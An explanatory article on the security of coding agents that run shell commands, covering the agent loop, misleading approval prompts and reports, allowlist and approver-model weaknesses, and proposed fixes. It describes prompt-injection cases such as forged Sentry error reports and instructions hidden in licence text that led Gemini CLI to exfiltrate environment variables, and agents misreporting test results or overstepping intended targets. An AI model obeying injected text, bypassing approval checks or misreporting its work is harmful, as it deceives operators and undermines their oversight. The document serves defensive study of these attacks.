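# Security of coding agents that run shell commands and show the results to a person

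## How a command reaches the shell and its output reaches the screen

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run shell commands on a computer. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls in that text, asks for approval where its settings require it, and draws the screen. A person, called the operator, supervises the work and acts on what the screen shows, for instance by approving a command or merging a change into a shared codebase.

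According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command the operator could, including version control, package managers and scripts. The operator's control depends on what the display shows, which can differ from what happened. An approval prompt may omit part of a command, output may be cut short, and the agent may report in its closing summary that tests passed when they failed. Whether the cause is an attacker or a bug, the operator then agrees to something they did not intend.

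### Shells, terminals and exit codes

POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, defines a shell as a program that interprets text as commands (The Open Group, 2024). Bash and zsh are common shells. A terminal is a device, now nearly always a window, that takes keystrokes and displays the characters programs write. A pseudo-terminal offers programs the same interface in software, so a harness can take the terminal's place and collect what a program writes.

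Programs write to two numbered channels. Standard output, number 1, carries the results, and standard error, number 2, usually carries diagnostic messages such as warnings. Both normally appear on the same screen, with nothing to show which channel a line came through. When a program ends, it also returns a number called the exit code, or exit status in POSIX. Zero means success by convention, and other values mean failure or some special outcome. The operator sees this number only if the harness displays it.

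The Open Group (2024) lists seven steps in how a shell handles a command: it reads the input, splits it into words and operators, parses these into commands, expands variables and patterns, sets up redirections (which can send output to a file, for example), executes the program, and optionally waits for it to finish and collects the exit code. Because of the expansion step, the text on the screen can differ from what runs. A variable, an alias or the search path can change which program starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies the aliases and functions from the user's shell startup file to every command, so a familiar name may stand for something longer.

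A command can fail even when the shell reports an exit code of zero, which normally means success. In a pipeline, where a vertical bar feeds one command's output into the next, the exit code is that of the last command unless the `pipefail` option is on. For example, `npm test | tail -n 20` runs a JavaScript project's tests and keeps the last twenty lines of output. If the tests fail but `tail` succeeds, the exit code is zero. Sending a command to the background with an ampersand also yields zero, even if the command later fails.

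### One request, followed through the loop

The loop that joins model and shell is short. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for OpenAI's agent, and Anthropic's documentation describes nearly the same cycle:

1. The model receives the request together with its instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far. It writes a message, a tool call (a structured request that contains the command text), or both.
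2. The harness checks the call against its rules. It may run the command at once because an allowlist covers it, refuse it, pass it to an approver model that decides in the operator's place, or show the operator an approval prompt.
3. If the command may run, the harness hands it to a shell.
4. The harness collects the result and appends it to the conversation. Anthropic's *Bash tool* tells developers to return both standard output and standard error to the model. Some or all of this also goes to the screen.
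5. The model reads the longer conversation and continues from step 1. The loop ends when it writes a message without a tool call.

When an operator refuses a command, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result, just as it would receive the command's output. It then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, so the operator may soon see a differently worded command.

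Suppose the operator types "run the tests and fix what fails". Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* walks through a session of just this kind, in which three tests fail because of a fault in a file called `auth.ts`. In Claude Code's Manual mode, where file edits and shell commands need approval, the operator would read something at six points:

| What happens | What the operator reads |
| --- | --- |
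| The model proposes `npm test` | Approval prompt with the command |
| The tests run and three fail | Command output |
| The model reads `auth.ts` and its test file | No prompt, since both files lie inside the project |
| The model proposes an edit to `auth.ts` | Approval prompt with the change |
| The model proposes `npm test` again | Approval prompt with the command |
| All three tests pass | Command output |
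| The model writes a message and calls no tool | The agent's report |

For the edit, a University of Virginia course page on Claude Code describes a coloured diff, which sets removed and added lines apart.

Ordinary settings remove several of these readings. Anthropic names `npm test` as a sensible command to allow in advance, which removes two prompts. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code also starts interactive terminal sessions in Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the operator. The operator then has only the output and the report to read, and someone in a hurry will read only the report: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

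### Three displays and what each is evidence of

The harness draws the approval prompt, but the model writes the command inside it. If the harness shows the command whole and unaltered, the prompt is good evidence of what the model asked to run, but much weaker evidence of what the command will do. For example, `npm test` starts whatever script the project's configuration file lists under "test", so the prompt looks the same whether that script runs a test suite or deletes a directory.

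Command output includes the program's own text and any text it prints that other people wrote, such as a log entry, a file name, or a dependency's error message. It is the closest thing the operator has to a record of events, but it shows only that some process wrote those bytes, not that they are true. The harness also limits how much of it the model receives. By default, Claude Code reads back 30,000 characters of a command's output, and when a successful command produces more than a set limit, the model gets a file path and a preview instead of the full text. What the model says about a long build log may therefore be based on only part of it.

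The model alone writes the agent's report. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, and Bolin describes the closing message as the signal that it has ended. The basic cycle does not compare this message with an exit code. In Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, the agent hands back something it "believes works", and the person then checks the work by hand. The report is evidence of what the model wrote based on what it had read, which may be second-hand. When Claude Code delegates work to a subagent (a separate run of the model with its own conversation), the main conversation receives only the subagent's final result, without the commands or output behind it. In long sessions the harness also replaces earlier messages with a summary, which can lose detail.

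A developer who builds an interface on top of an agent can accidentally make the model's report look like command output. Anthropic's developer kit ends each session with a `ResultMessage` object, which repeats the text of the model's final message and adds cost and usage figures. A dashboard that displays this text under the heading "Result" shows the model's prose where a reader would expect test results.

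### How a display comes to be false

People outside the session can write text that ends up in it and affects the terminal or the model. Escape sequences, which are control characters that a terminal acts on instead of printing, can move or erase what the operator sees. Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or command output that the model treats as an instruction although the operator did not give it. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes prompt injection to the form in which models receive their input. The operator's request, the project's files and live data from outside all arrive in a single stream of tokens, the units of text a model processes, with no structural boundary between instructions to follow and text to read. This slightly overstates the problem in current harnesses, since Codex, for one, labels tool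 output as tool output. The label is only a cue, however, and does not prevent the model from following an instruction in that output.

Liu and colleagues group the entry points into project files (including their names), add-ons that developers download to guide the agent's behaviour, and connected services. A case from June 2026 involved a connected service called Sentry, which collects error reports from running applications. Developers can link Sentry to a coding agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports how researchers at the firm Tenet Security exploited this link. Anyone who has a project's submission key can send Sentry an error report, and the key is public by design because web pages carry it in their code. An attacker submits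 a fake error formatted to imitate Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer later asks the agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetches them, finds what looks like official guidance and runs the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges.

An operator who opened the same error report probably would not have noticed the forged advice, since it looked identical to the real thing. Tenet reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and counts 2,388 organizations with usable keys exposed. Tenet is an agent security company, so it has an interest in these numbers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* offers more telling evidence, reporting that agents at more than 100 companies ran the researchers' test code. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that telling the agents to ignore the injected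 text did not help. Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem on June 3, but that filter does not cover other services that return outsiders' text.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues already demonstrated this weakness in 2025 in *Your AI, My Shell*. They planted 314 instructions in coding rule files, which developers download to set an agent's style and conventions, and then gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot normal tasks. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the set-up. The models are now more than a year old, and the experiment ran with approvals switched off, so it measured how readily a model obeys planted text, not how often an operator would have caught the command. It also counted an attack as successful only if an unauthorized command ran. That definition is too narrow for someone who relies on the screen, because injected text could just as well lead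 the model to leave a fact out of its report.

A harness can go wrong without any hostile text. Attackers do look for such faults, and researchers have published flaws in several products that let code run before or without the operator's approval. Claude Code's documented behaviour includes milder cases. On Linux, it can cap the memory that commands use. When they exceed the cap, the operating system kills a command, but the result doesn't mention the cap, so the operator may look for a bug in the code. The harness also has to interpret an exit code of 1. Claude Code treats it as a normal result for a short list of commands, such as `grep` and `diff`, and as a failure for all others, including `cmp`, where it only means that two files differ. These examples mostly produce false alarms, but showing a failed command as a success would do more damage.

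The model's own mistakes cause the remaining false displays. It can misread a log, describe a check that never ran, or choose a command that hides the result. In the pipeline example above, the model picked a command whose exit code could not reveal a failed test, and it might then report success even though the harness worked correctly and nobody attacked the system. The source of a false display matters because a fix for one source does not fix the others. Stripping control characters from output does not help when the model misreads that output, and a more accurate model will not restore the end of a command that the approval prompt cut off.

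### What the operator does next, and what it costs

What a false display costs depends on what the operator does after reading it.

- Approving a command lets it run, normally with the operator's own privileges. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before it edits it, so a bad edit is cheap to undo. Snapshots do not reach databases, outside services or deployments, and an approved command that empties a production table leaves the operator looking for a backup.
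- Pasting a command from the agent's report into a separate terminal takes it out of the harness altogether. No rule checks it and no sandbox (operating-system limits on the files, networks and programs a command can reach) contains it. Even inside the harness the cover is partial: Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool, Bolin writes, and leaves out tools that come from MCP servers.
- Opening a link sends a request from a browser in which the operator is probably logged in to several services. The visible text may hide the true destination, where a fake login page can collect a password. The address itself may contain something the model read in the project, such as an access key, and the receiving server then has it.
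- Merging a change spreads it to everyone who builds from the same code. Liu and colleagues found that taking away the agent's terminal access did not fully stop their attacks, because the agent could still write harmful system calls into source files, and developers would run those later as part of their normal work.
- Deploying puts the change in front of users. The team can roll the software back to the previous version, but that does not recall data that has already leaked or payments that have already gone out.
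- An operator who has seen a long run of clean displays may stop checking, by choosing a more permissive mode or by adding a permanent rule that allows a command. Claude Code can apply such settings across a whole organization. If the displays were false, later harmful actions go through without any warning, each one a silent pass, and the cost grows until somebody notices the damage by other means.

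## Choosing which commands run without asking

When the model proposes a command, the harness can ask the operator for approval, check the command against an allowlist, pass it to an approver model, or just run it. Claude Code offers all four and lets the operator combine them, so the operator has to decide which to use for each command.

Asking before every command leaves the decision with the person who knows what the request meant and doesn't rely on a parser or second model being right, but it demands that person's attention. An allowlist takes almost no time or money to run, and it is easy to inspect and test because the same text always produces the same result. But somebody has to write it, and it works only if a command's effects are clear from its text. An approver model can assess commands that nobody foresaw and compare them with what the operator asked for. It adds time and money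 to each decision, and the operator has no written rules for predicting its mistakes. Running everything without asking suits long unattended jobs on a machine that holds nothing worth losing, which in practice means inside a tight sandbox.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes choosing which commands run without asking as a trade-off between fatigue and security, and notes that "always allow" options relieve fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do. Fatigue is the main argument against asking every time, so its severity matters.

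### What people do with a prompt they see all day

Users accept nearly every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one command in a thousand is harmful, someone who judged every command correctly would still accept 99.9% of them. The August post also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read some of what they are shown, although a plan is also easier to disagree with than a command like `npm test`.

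The same post reports a direct test of attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's approver model, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

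Anthropic sells the product that this result favours, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. Someone whose terminal could reach a production database would presumably read more carefully, though the experiment gives no way to estimate by how much. Fatigue also seems to be only part of the problem. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone would not make the approval prompt a reliable check.

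*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of all respondents, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands and 68% about leaked secrets, but the concerned respondents did not review more closely than the others. The 65 developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other respondents for six of the seven action types. One possible explanation in the paper is that people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

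*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 repeat code reviewers over time, across 11,429 reviews of changes that agents proposed. The reviewers judged finished changes rather than commands. As they gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The rise tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which counts against the explanation that the agents were getting better.

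This also happens with other software. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on older research into security warnings and phone permissions, and concludes that people shown a prompt may not understand the request or assess its consequences.

Fatigue also leads people to loosen their settings. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It also reports that 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. A team's policy of asking every time may therefore not last, because its members will loosen it one click at a time. Many of the rules they write are also far broader than they look. Anthropic found that 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, and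 a rule that allows any Python command lets the agent do almost anything.

### Where allowlists fail

To check a command against an allowlist, the harness works out which programs the command string names and looks them up. If they are all on the list, the harness usually passes the original string to a shell, which interprets it again by its own rules. Where the two interpretations differ, a command that the operator never allowed can run without a prompt.

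When Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025, it had a flaw in how it checked commands against its list of approved programs. The security company Tracebit reported the flaw two days later. An operator who approved a harmless search command could tell the harness not to ask again for that program during the session. The harness then checked only the program name at the start of each later command, so it ran any longer command that began with that program without asking, whatever came after it. Tracebit hid instructions for the model in a project's long licence text, which a person would stop reading after a few words. For the attack to work, the operator only had to ask what the project was about and allow the search.

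Gemini CLI also had a display fault. It printed the commands it ran automatically, but Tracebit found a way to hide the harmful part. The operator saw an ordinary search while the machine sent its environment variables, which often contain access keys, to an outside server. Google first gave the report a low severity, raised it sharply on 23 July, and released the fix in version 0.1.14 on 25 July. The fixed version shows the whole command and asks about each additional program in it. Google also pointed out that it offers sandboxes and displays a permanent red warning when none is on, but running without a sandbox was the default.

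Tracebit tried the same attack on Codex and Claude Code in 2025 and credited both with robust command parsing. Better parsing is not enough, however. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a preprint from November, tested the checkers of eight coding agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI, Cline and Mistral Vibe. Claude Code was not tested because Li excluded closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking.

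Li judges each test command by its observed effects, which avoids any argument about what the command ought to mean. Li gives the command to the vendor's unmodified checker and records the verdict. Separately, Li runs the same command in Bash, inside a container with no network, and records which programs start and which files change. A case counts as a violation if the checker returns "allow" and the observed effects break the policy. Li leaves commands that do nothing forbidden out of the count, so garbled attack strings cannot skew a checker's results in either direction.

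Li traces the violations to 17 root causes, of which 15 are defects in enforcement and two are permissive defaults for unattended use. The failures occur at three points:

- Parsing. The checker and Bash disagree about where one command ends and the next begins, so the checker never looks at the second command. An explicit rule against that command does not help, since the rule never gets to see it.
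- The program's own arguments. Checker and shell agree perfectly, but a program that people think of as read-only accepts an argument that names an output file or a helper program to start. Li built 55 cases entirely from programs on the allowlist, and the eight checkers let through between 9 and 47 of them.
- Confinement. In one product, a command that matched an allow rule also ran outside the sandbox that the operator had switched on. A rule meant to save a prompt removed a protection that would have stopped the damage.

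Li reported the flaws to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and gave them the usual 90 days, so fixes may be pending until late February 2027. To check that the flaws matter in practice, Li also ran the real products with two current models, and forbidden effects occurred in all 16 pairings of product and model. The prompts asked directly for the test commands, so the trials show that the flaws are reachable but give little evidence of how often an attacker would reach them.

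Vendors have also seen this problem before. Li counts 171 public advisories about bypassed shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Ten mainstream agents account for 58 of them, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, accounts for the other 113. The count partly reflects how hard people were looking, but the rate is high enough that assuming any one patch will be the last would be unwise.

An allowlist entry that names only a program permits everything that program can do, with any arguments. Rules that also fix the arguments are safer than rules that end in a wildcard. It is also worth checking that allowed commands still run inside the sandbox.

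### Reading the command only once

Li's proposed repair, ShellPlan, removes the second reading. It works in six steps:

1. ShellPlan compiles the command string into a plan, which lists the programs, their arguments and the files they read from or write to. It accepts only a strict subset of Bash and refers anything else to the operator.
2. It checks every program in the plan against the policy, including programs nested inside other commands. Interpreters go to the operator, because they can run any code.
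3. It compares the arguments with a specification of what is permitted for each of 20 common utilities. Checkers more often try to list the dangerous arguments, and that list is never complete. One vendor had written guards for 15 programs, and 20 of the 55 cases still passed.
4. Before any `git` command, it reads the project's `git` configuration, which can name helper programs for `git` to start, and proceeds only if every setting is on a list of harmless ones.
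5. It expands variables and file patterns itself and checks the resulting arguments again. If output goes to a file, it checks the location once more at the moment it opens the file.
6. It starts each program directly through `execve`, the system call that launches a program. No shell receives the text, and the sandbox stays as the operator configured it.

ShellPlan blocked all 4,174 attack cases in Li's test suites. In a separate trial with ten models, 62 of 90 attack runs succeeded without any gate and none succeeded with ShellPlan. A language model acting as judge let 6 through and took about six seconds per task, compared with just over a millisecond for ShellPlan.

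The models completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks under ShellPlan, against 93 without a gate. Most of the loss came from four smaller models, which dropped from 33 of 40 to 18, while six frontier models still finished 56 of 60. When ShellPlan refused a command, the stronger models usually found another way to write it. A supervised team would see a smaller loss, because 40 of the 100 tasks deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan does not support, and nobody was present to approve the commands it referred for approval. With an operator present, some of those failures would have become extra prompts, which would again contribute to fatigue.

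The number of extra prompts depends on how an agent writes its commands. Li replayed recorded sessions from two collections. ShellPlan allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps in the first and none of 108 in the second. The agent in the second collection began every command by changing directory, which ShellPlan cannot yet handle. Supporting this pattern would remove most of the difference.

ShellPlan's score of zero deserves some caution because Li wrote both the repair and most of the attacks on it, and two rounds of auditing had found 14 security faults in earlier versions of ShellPlan itself. The threat model also leaves out secrecy, so an allowed command that reads a password file outside the project does not count as a violation. And no specification of arguments can cover a program that runs the project's own code, so `npm test` falls outside ShellPlan's guarantee.

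### Letting a model decide

An approver model can, in principle, account for context that a list cannot, such as whether the operator asked for a particular deletion. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview on 24 March 2026. Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July and the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan. If a downloaded project's settings file selects the mode without permission checks, the session starts in Manual mode instead.

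According to Anthropic's engineering post, auto mode immediately runs tools that only read or search files, commands that match a narrow allow rule, and edits to files inside the project. The reasoning for allowing edits is that people can review them later through version control. Everything else, including the remaining shell commands, goes to a classifier. Broad allow rules, such as one for any Python command, stop applying while auto mode is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

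The classifier has two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model rereads the same input, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision. The agent receives the reason for a block and normally tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the operator.

The classifier receives the operator's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes command output because that is where injected text would arrive. A separate probe scans the output and warns the agent if it looks like an attack. The drawback is that the classifier cannot determine where a detail came from. If the operator says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a particular one, the classifier cannot determine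 whether a query returned that job's name or the agent guessed it.

Two error rates describe such a system: the false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks. In figures Anthropic had published by early April 2026, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because there were only 52 of these cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

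In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic acknowledges in its post that switching to auto mode is therefore arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

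In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested for this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests with a clear intention but unclear limits, such as cancelling "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. A fixed policy determined which targets each request covered. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a language model judged each against the policy. A human checked 50 of those judgments and agreed with 44.

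| Test | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, real oversteps and real traffic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% (64 of 91) | 31.9% (22 of 69) |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% (115 of 142) | 19.8% (22 of 111) |
| Anthropic, planted commands, August 2026 | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |

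The 17% and 70% rates come from different kinds of cases, so the gap between them isn't evidence that either measurement was bad. Anthropic collected accidents from everyday work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, and say that the rates are not comparable. Their stress test does show that the classifier recognizes actions that look dangerous but does much worse when an ordinary-looking command has the wrong target. The classifier let through 94.4% of harmful actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks explains part of that difference. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks that ended safely and successfully only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

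The remaining harm came through file edits, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. When the agent could not find the tool it expected for deleting stored files, it opened the project file that listed them and removed the entries there. The classifier did not check these edits because edits inside the project run without review. The agent was not trying to evade anything. A team that keeps live configuration or infrastructure definitions in its project should not assume that such edits are harmless until somebody reviews them.

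Anthropic has since changed the classifier. It now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether a push goes to a public or private destination. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases during a two-week pilot, and the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic's repairs. Anthropic also re-graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

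According to the August post, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running under Codex's automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. However, the latest Claude models resisted nearly as well with permission checks off, where 0.09% of attacks succeeded, so the results reflect the models more than the approver. The attacks had also been tuned on an older Claude model. The developer and commentator Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic has solved the problem, which seems reasonable. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, demonstrated a way to bypass the approval step of coding agents.

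### Judging a command by its effects

Allowlists and approver models like auto mode judge the text of a command, which may not show its effects, as with `npm test`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete the earlier build and rebuild the software. The command deletes a build folder in one project and the source code and its history in another, so an approver that reads only the command cannot judge both cases correctly.

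The Caper system runs a command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the changes. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A second model compares a short report of these effects with the operator's request. If it approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

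Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-sounding tool destroys a file, each paired with a twin whose tool is safe. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode and in 7.8% under Caper, which blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Strictness alone could not have achieved this, because the same approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it had no report of effects and could only suspect harm. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% under auto mode and 6.7% under Caper.

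Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model to keep the approvers equal, so the comparison is fair to the method but less fair to Anthropic's product. Caper's median decision time is 3.2 seconds, about the same as for the approver without evidence, so speed is no obstacle. Commands that need live outside services are a harder problem, because a snapshot cannot undo a sent message or a deletion from a remote database. A program could also detect the trial run and wait until later to do harm, and neither set of tasks includes an attacker who tries this.

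### A worked example

This rough comparison assumes that an agent proposes 100 commands a day that need a decision, over 220 working days a year, and that one in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 22,000 commands and 22 harmful ones a year, or one harmful command every ten working days. Based on Anthropic's experiment, a fresh reader has a 17% chance of noticing a harmful command, and a tired reader has a 5% chance. For the allowlist, it also assumes that the rules cover 80 of the 100 daily commands and let through a quarter of the harmful ones, and that a fresh reader judges the rest. The approver model appears twice, once with Anthropic's rates and once with those that Ji and colleagues measured on the actions it reviewed.

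| Choice | Share of harmful commands stopped | Harmful commands that run in a year | Interruptions in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask every time, fresh reader | 17% | 18 | 22,000 prompts |
| Ask every time, tired reader | 5% | 21 | 22,000 prompts |
| Allowlist, fresh reader for the rest | 13% | 19 | 4,400 prompts |
| Approver model, clearly dangerous commands | 89% | 2 | About 90 wrong blocks |
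| Approver model, ambiguous requests | 30% | 15 | About 7,000 wrong blocks |
| Run everything | 0% | 22 | None |

The assumption of one in 1,000 is a guess, but changing it scales every row of the third column by the same factor and doesn't affect their order. The chance that the reader notices a harmful command matters much more. On these figures, a tired reader answers 22,000 prompts a year and catches about one harmful command, which is hardly better than running everything. The allowlist removes four-fifths of the prompts but still leaves 19 harmful commands, because the reader misses most of what remains. If fewer prompts made the same person careful enough to notice half, the number would drop to about 14. A reader who catches more than nine in ten does better than the approver model, and some people probably manage that on some days.

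In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of them, so a person is a weak second check on everything the approver model allows. It is better to prompt users only for a few actions that nobody can undo, such as changes to a production database, which Anthropic still recommends that users review themselves. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they do read prompts when the question is large enough and they aren't asked too often.

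## Showing the person the real action in an approval prompt

An approval prompt often contains more than the command. In Claude Code, for instance, the model adds a one-line description of what it is trying to do. A busy operator tends to read that line, because "Install the project's dependencies" is easier to understand than a shell command with six options. If the description is wrong, the harness runs something other than what the operator meant to approve. Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* showed in 2025 that outsiders can forge what such prompts display (HITL stands for "human in the loop", the person who approves).

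Some harnesses print the command alongside the agent's summary, so *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) overstates the problem for them when it treats the whole prompt as a summary written by the agent. Printing the command is still not enough, because it can contain encoded text that nobody can read, run off the edge of the window, or name a file that is really a link to another file. The more thorough fix is to have software other than the model work out what the action is and generate the prompt from that.

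### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures had this problem long before coding agents did. A signature covers the bytes of a file, but the signer sees what a program renders from them. A contract could contain a field that displays one price today and another next month, and the signature would still be valid. The principle "what you see is what you sign" requires the display to match the signed content. According to Weng, attacks on signed documents have repeatedly violated this principle.

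Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, meet this requirement by showing each payment on their own screen. The owner's computer sends a proposed payment to the device, where a protected chip displays the amount and the recipient, and the owner confirms on the device. Malware that changes what the computer's monitor shows cannot change what the device displays.

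Security engineers call this kind of channel a trusted path. It connects a person directly to the component they trust, and no other software can alter what it shows, imitate it or answer for the person. Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows is an example. The operating system handles those keys itself, so an ordinary program showing a fake login screen cannot intercept them.

### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

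Weng combines these ideas into a property called Consent Integrity. It requires a mediator, a program between the agent and the rest of the machine that sees each action before it happens and draws the prompt. For every action with serious consequences, four conditions must hold:

1. Truthful rendering. The mediator works out what to show from the action itself, and not from anything the agent wrote about it.
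2. Faithfulness. The prompt shows every fact that matters for security, even if the command hides it behind an encoding. Weng lists network connections and their destinations, running code fetched from the network, reading credentials, irreversible destruction, gaining higher privileges, and writing outside the trusted project folder.
3. Trusted path. The agent cannot draw on the prompt, cover it or answer it.
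4. Binding. The approval authorizes that exact action and no other. The methods for this are the subject of the next section.

These conditions are harder to meet for a coding agent than for a wallet. A wallet's chip receives a fixed set of bytes that, with light decoding, can be shown as an amount and a recipient, which anyone can understand. A coding agent's action reaches the operating system as a request to start a program or write to a file, and the text of `bash setup.sh` or `npm test` does not show what the script will do. An attacker may control the agent, so the mediator can show the agent's explanation only as an unverified claim and has to produce its own from the low-level request.

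No mediator can do this for every command, and compiled programs are especially hard to inspect. Weng therefore proposes a weaker requirement that a real system could meet. The mediator shows every relevant fact it can reliably extract, and adds an uninspectable or high-risk label to anything it cannot classify. The operator may read "I cannot explain this action", but the target is zero silent passes, where a harmful action is presented as safe.

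### What the prototype caught and what it cost

Weng built part of such a mediator in about 500 lines of Python. It processes a command roughly as follows:

1. It removes padding, decodes hidden text and fills in variables.
2. If the command runs a local script, it reads the script and analyses the contents in the same way.
3. It checks where files came from. It reuses its verdict on a file that the agent wrote earlier in the session, and it treats a downloaded file as code from the network.
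4. It looks for the facts listed under the second condition and checks whether it can clear the command as harmless. A trust list of tools that may run without a prompt plays a large part in this.
5. It lets cleared commands run. For the others, it shows a prompt that names the danger or marks the command as uninspectable.

In Weng's example, the agent describes an encoded command as "Apply the recommended editor settings". The prototype's prompt warns that the command runs code from the network, names the server and prints the decoded text.

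To test the prototype on commands that were not hand-picked, Weng used two public collections. GTFOBins documents ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files or send data to another machine. Weng turned its entries into 1,330 concrete commands across 478 programs. The other collection, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal usage across 6,503 tools.

| Prototype's response | Abuses (GTFOBins) | Normal commands (tldr-pages) |
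| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt that names a danger | 30.5% (405) | 8.9% |
| Prompt marked uninspectable | 59.5% (792) | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% (133) | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90% of the abuses and silently passed the other 10%. However, it marked most of the flagged abuses only as uninspectable, and it put the same mark on an even larger share of normal commands. An operator who saw this mark all day would soon learn to ignore it. If they paid attention only to prompts that named a danger, they would be warned about roughly 30% of the abuses.

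The 10% figure may also make the prototype look worse than it is. Of the 133 abuses the prototype silently let through, 85 wrote to scratch folders such as `/tmp`, which is not always harmful. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that would do damage only when a later command used them, and the prototype is meant to catch that later command. Eight were basic operations such as creating a folder. The remaining 21, or 1.6% of all the abuses, exploited features of otherwise harmless tools, such as a text viewer that can start a shell.

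All 133 silent passes ran through a tool on the trust list, and 83.4% of the normal commands were marked uninspectable only because their tool was not on it. Adding a tool removes prompts for its normal uses but can let its abuses through. Removing a tool has the opposite effect. An empty list would produce a prompt for nearly everything, which would bring back the approval fatigue the list was meant to relieve.

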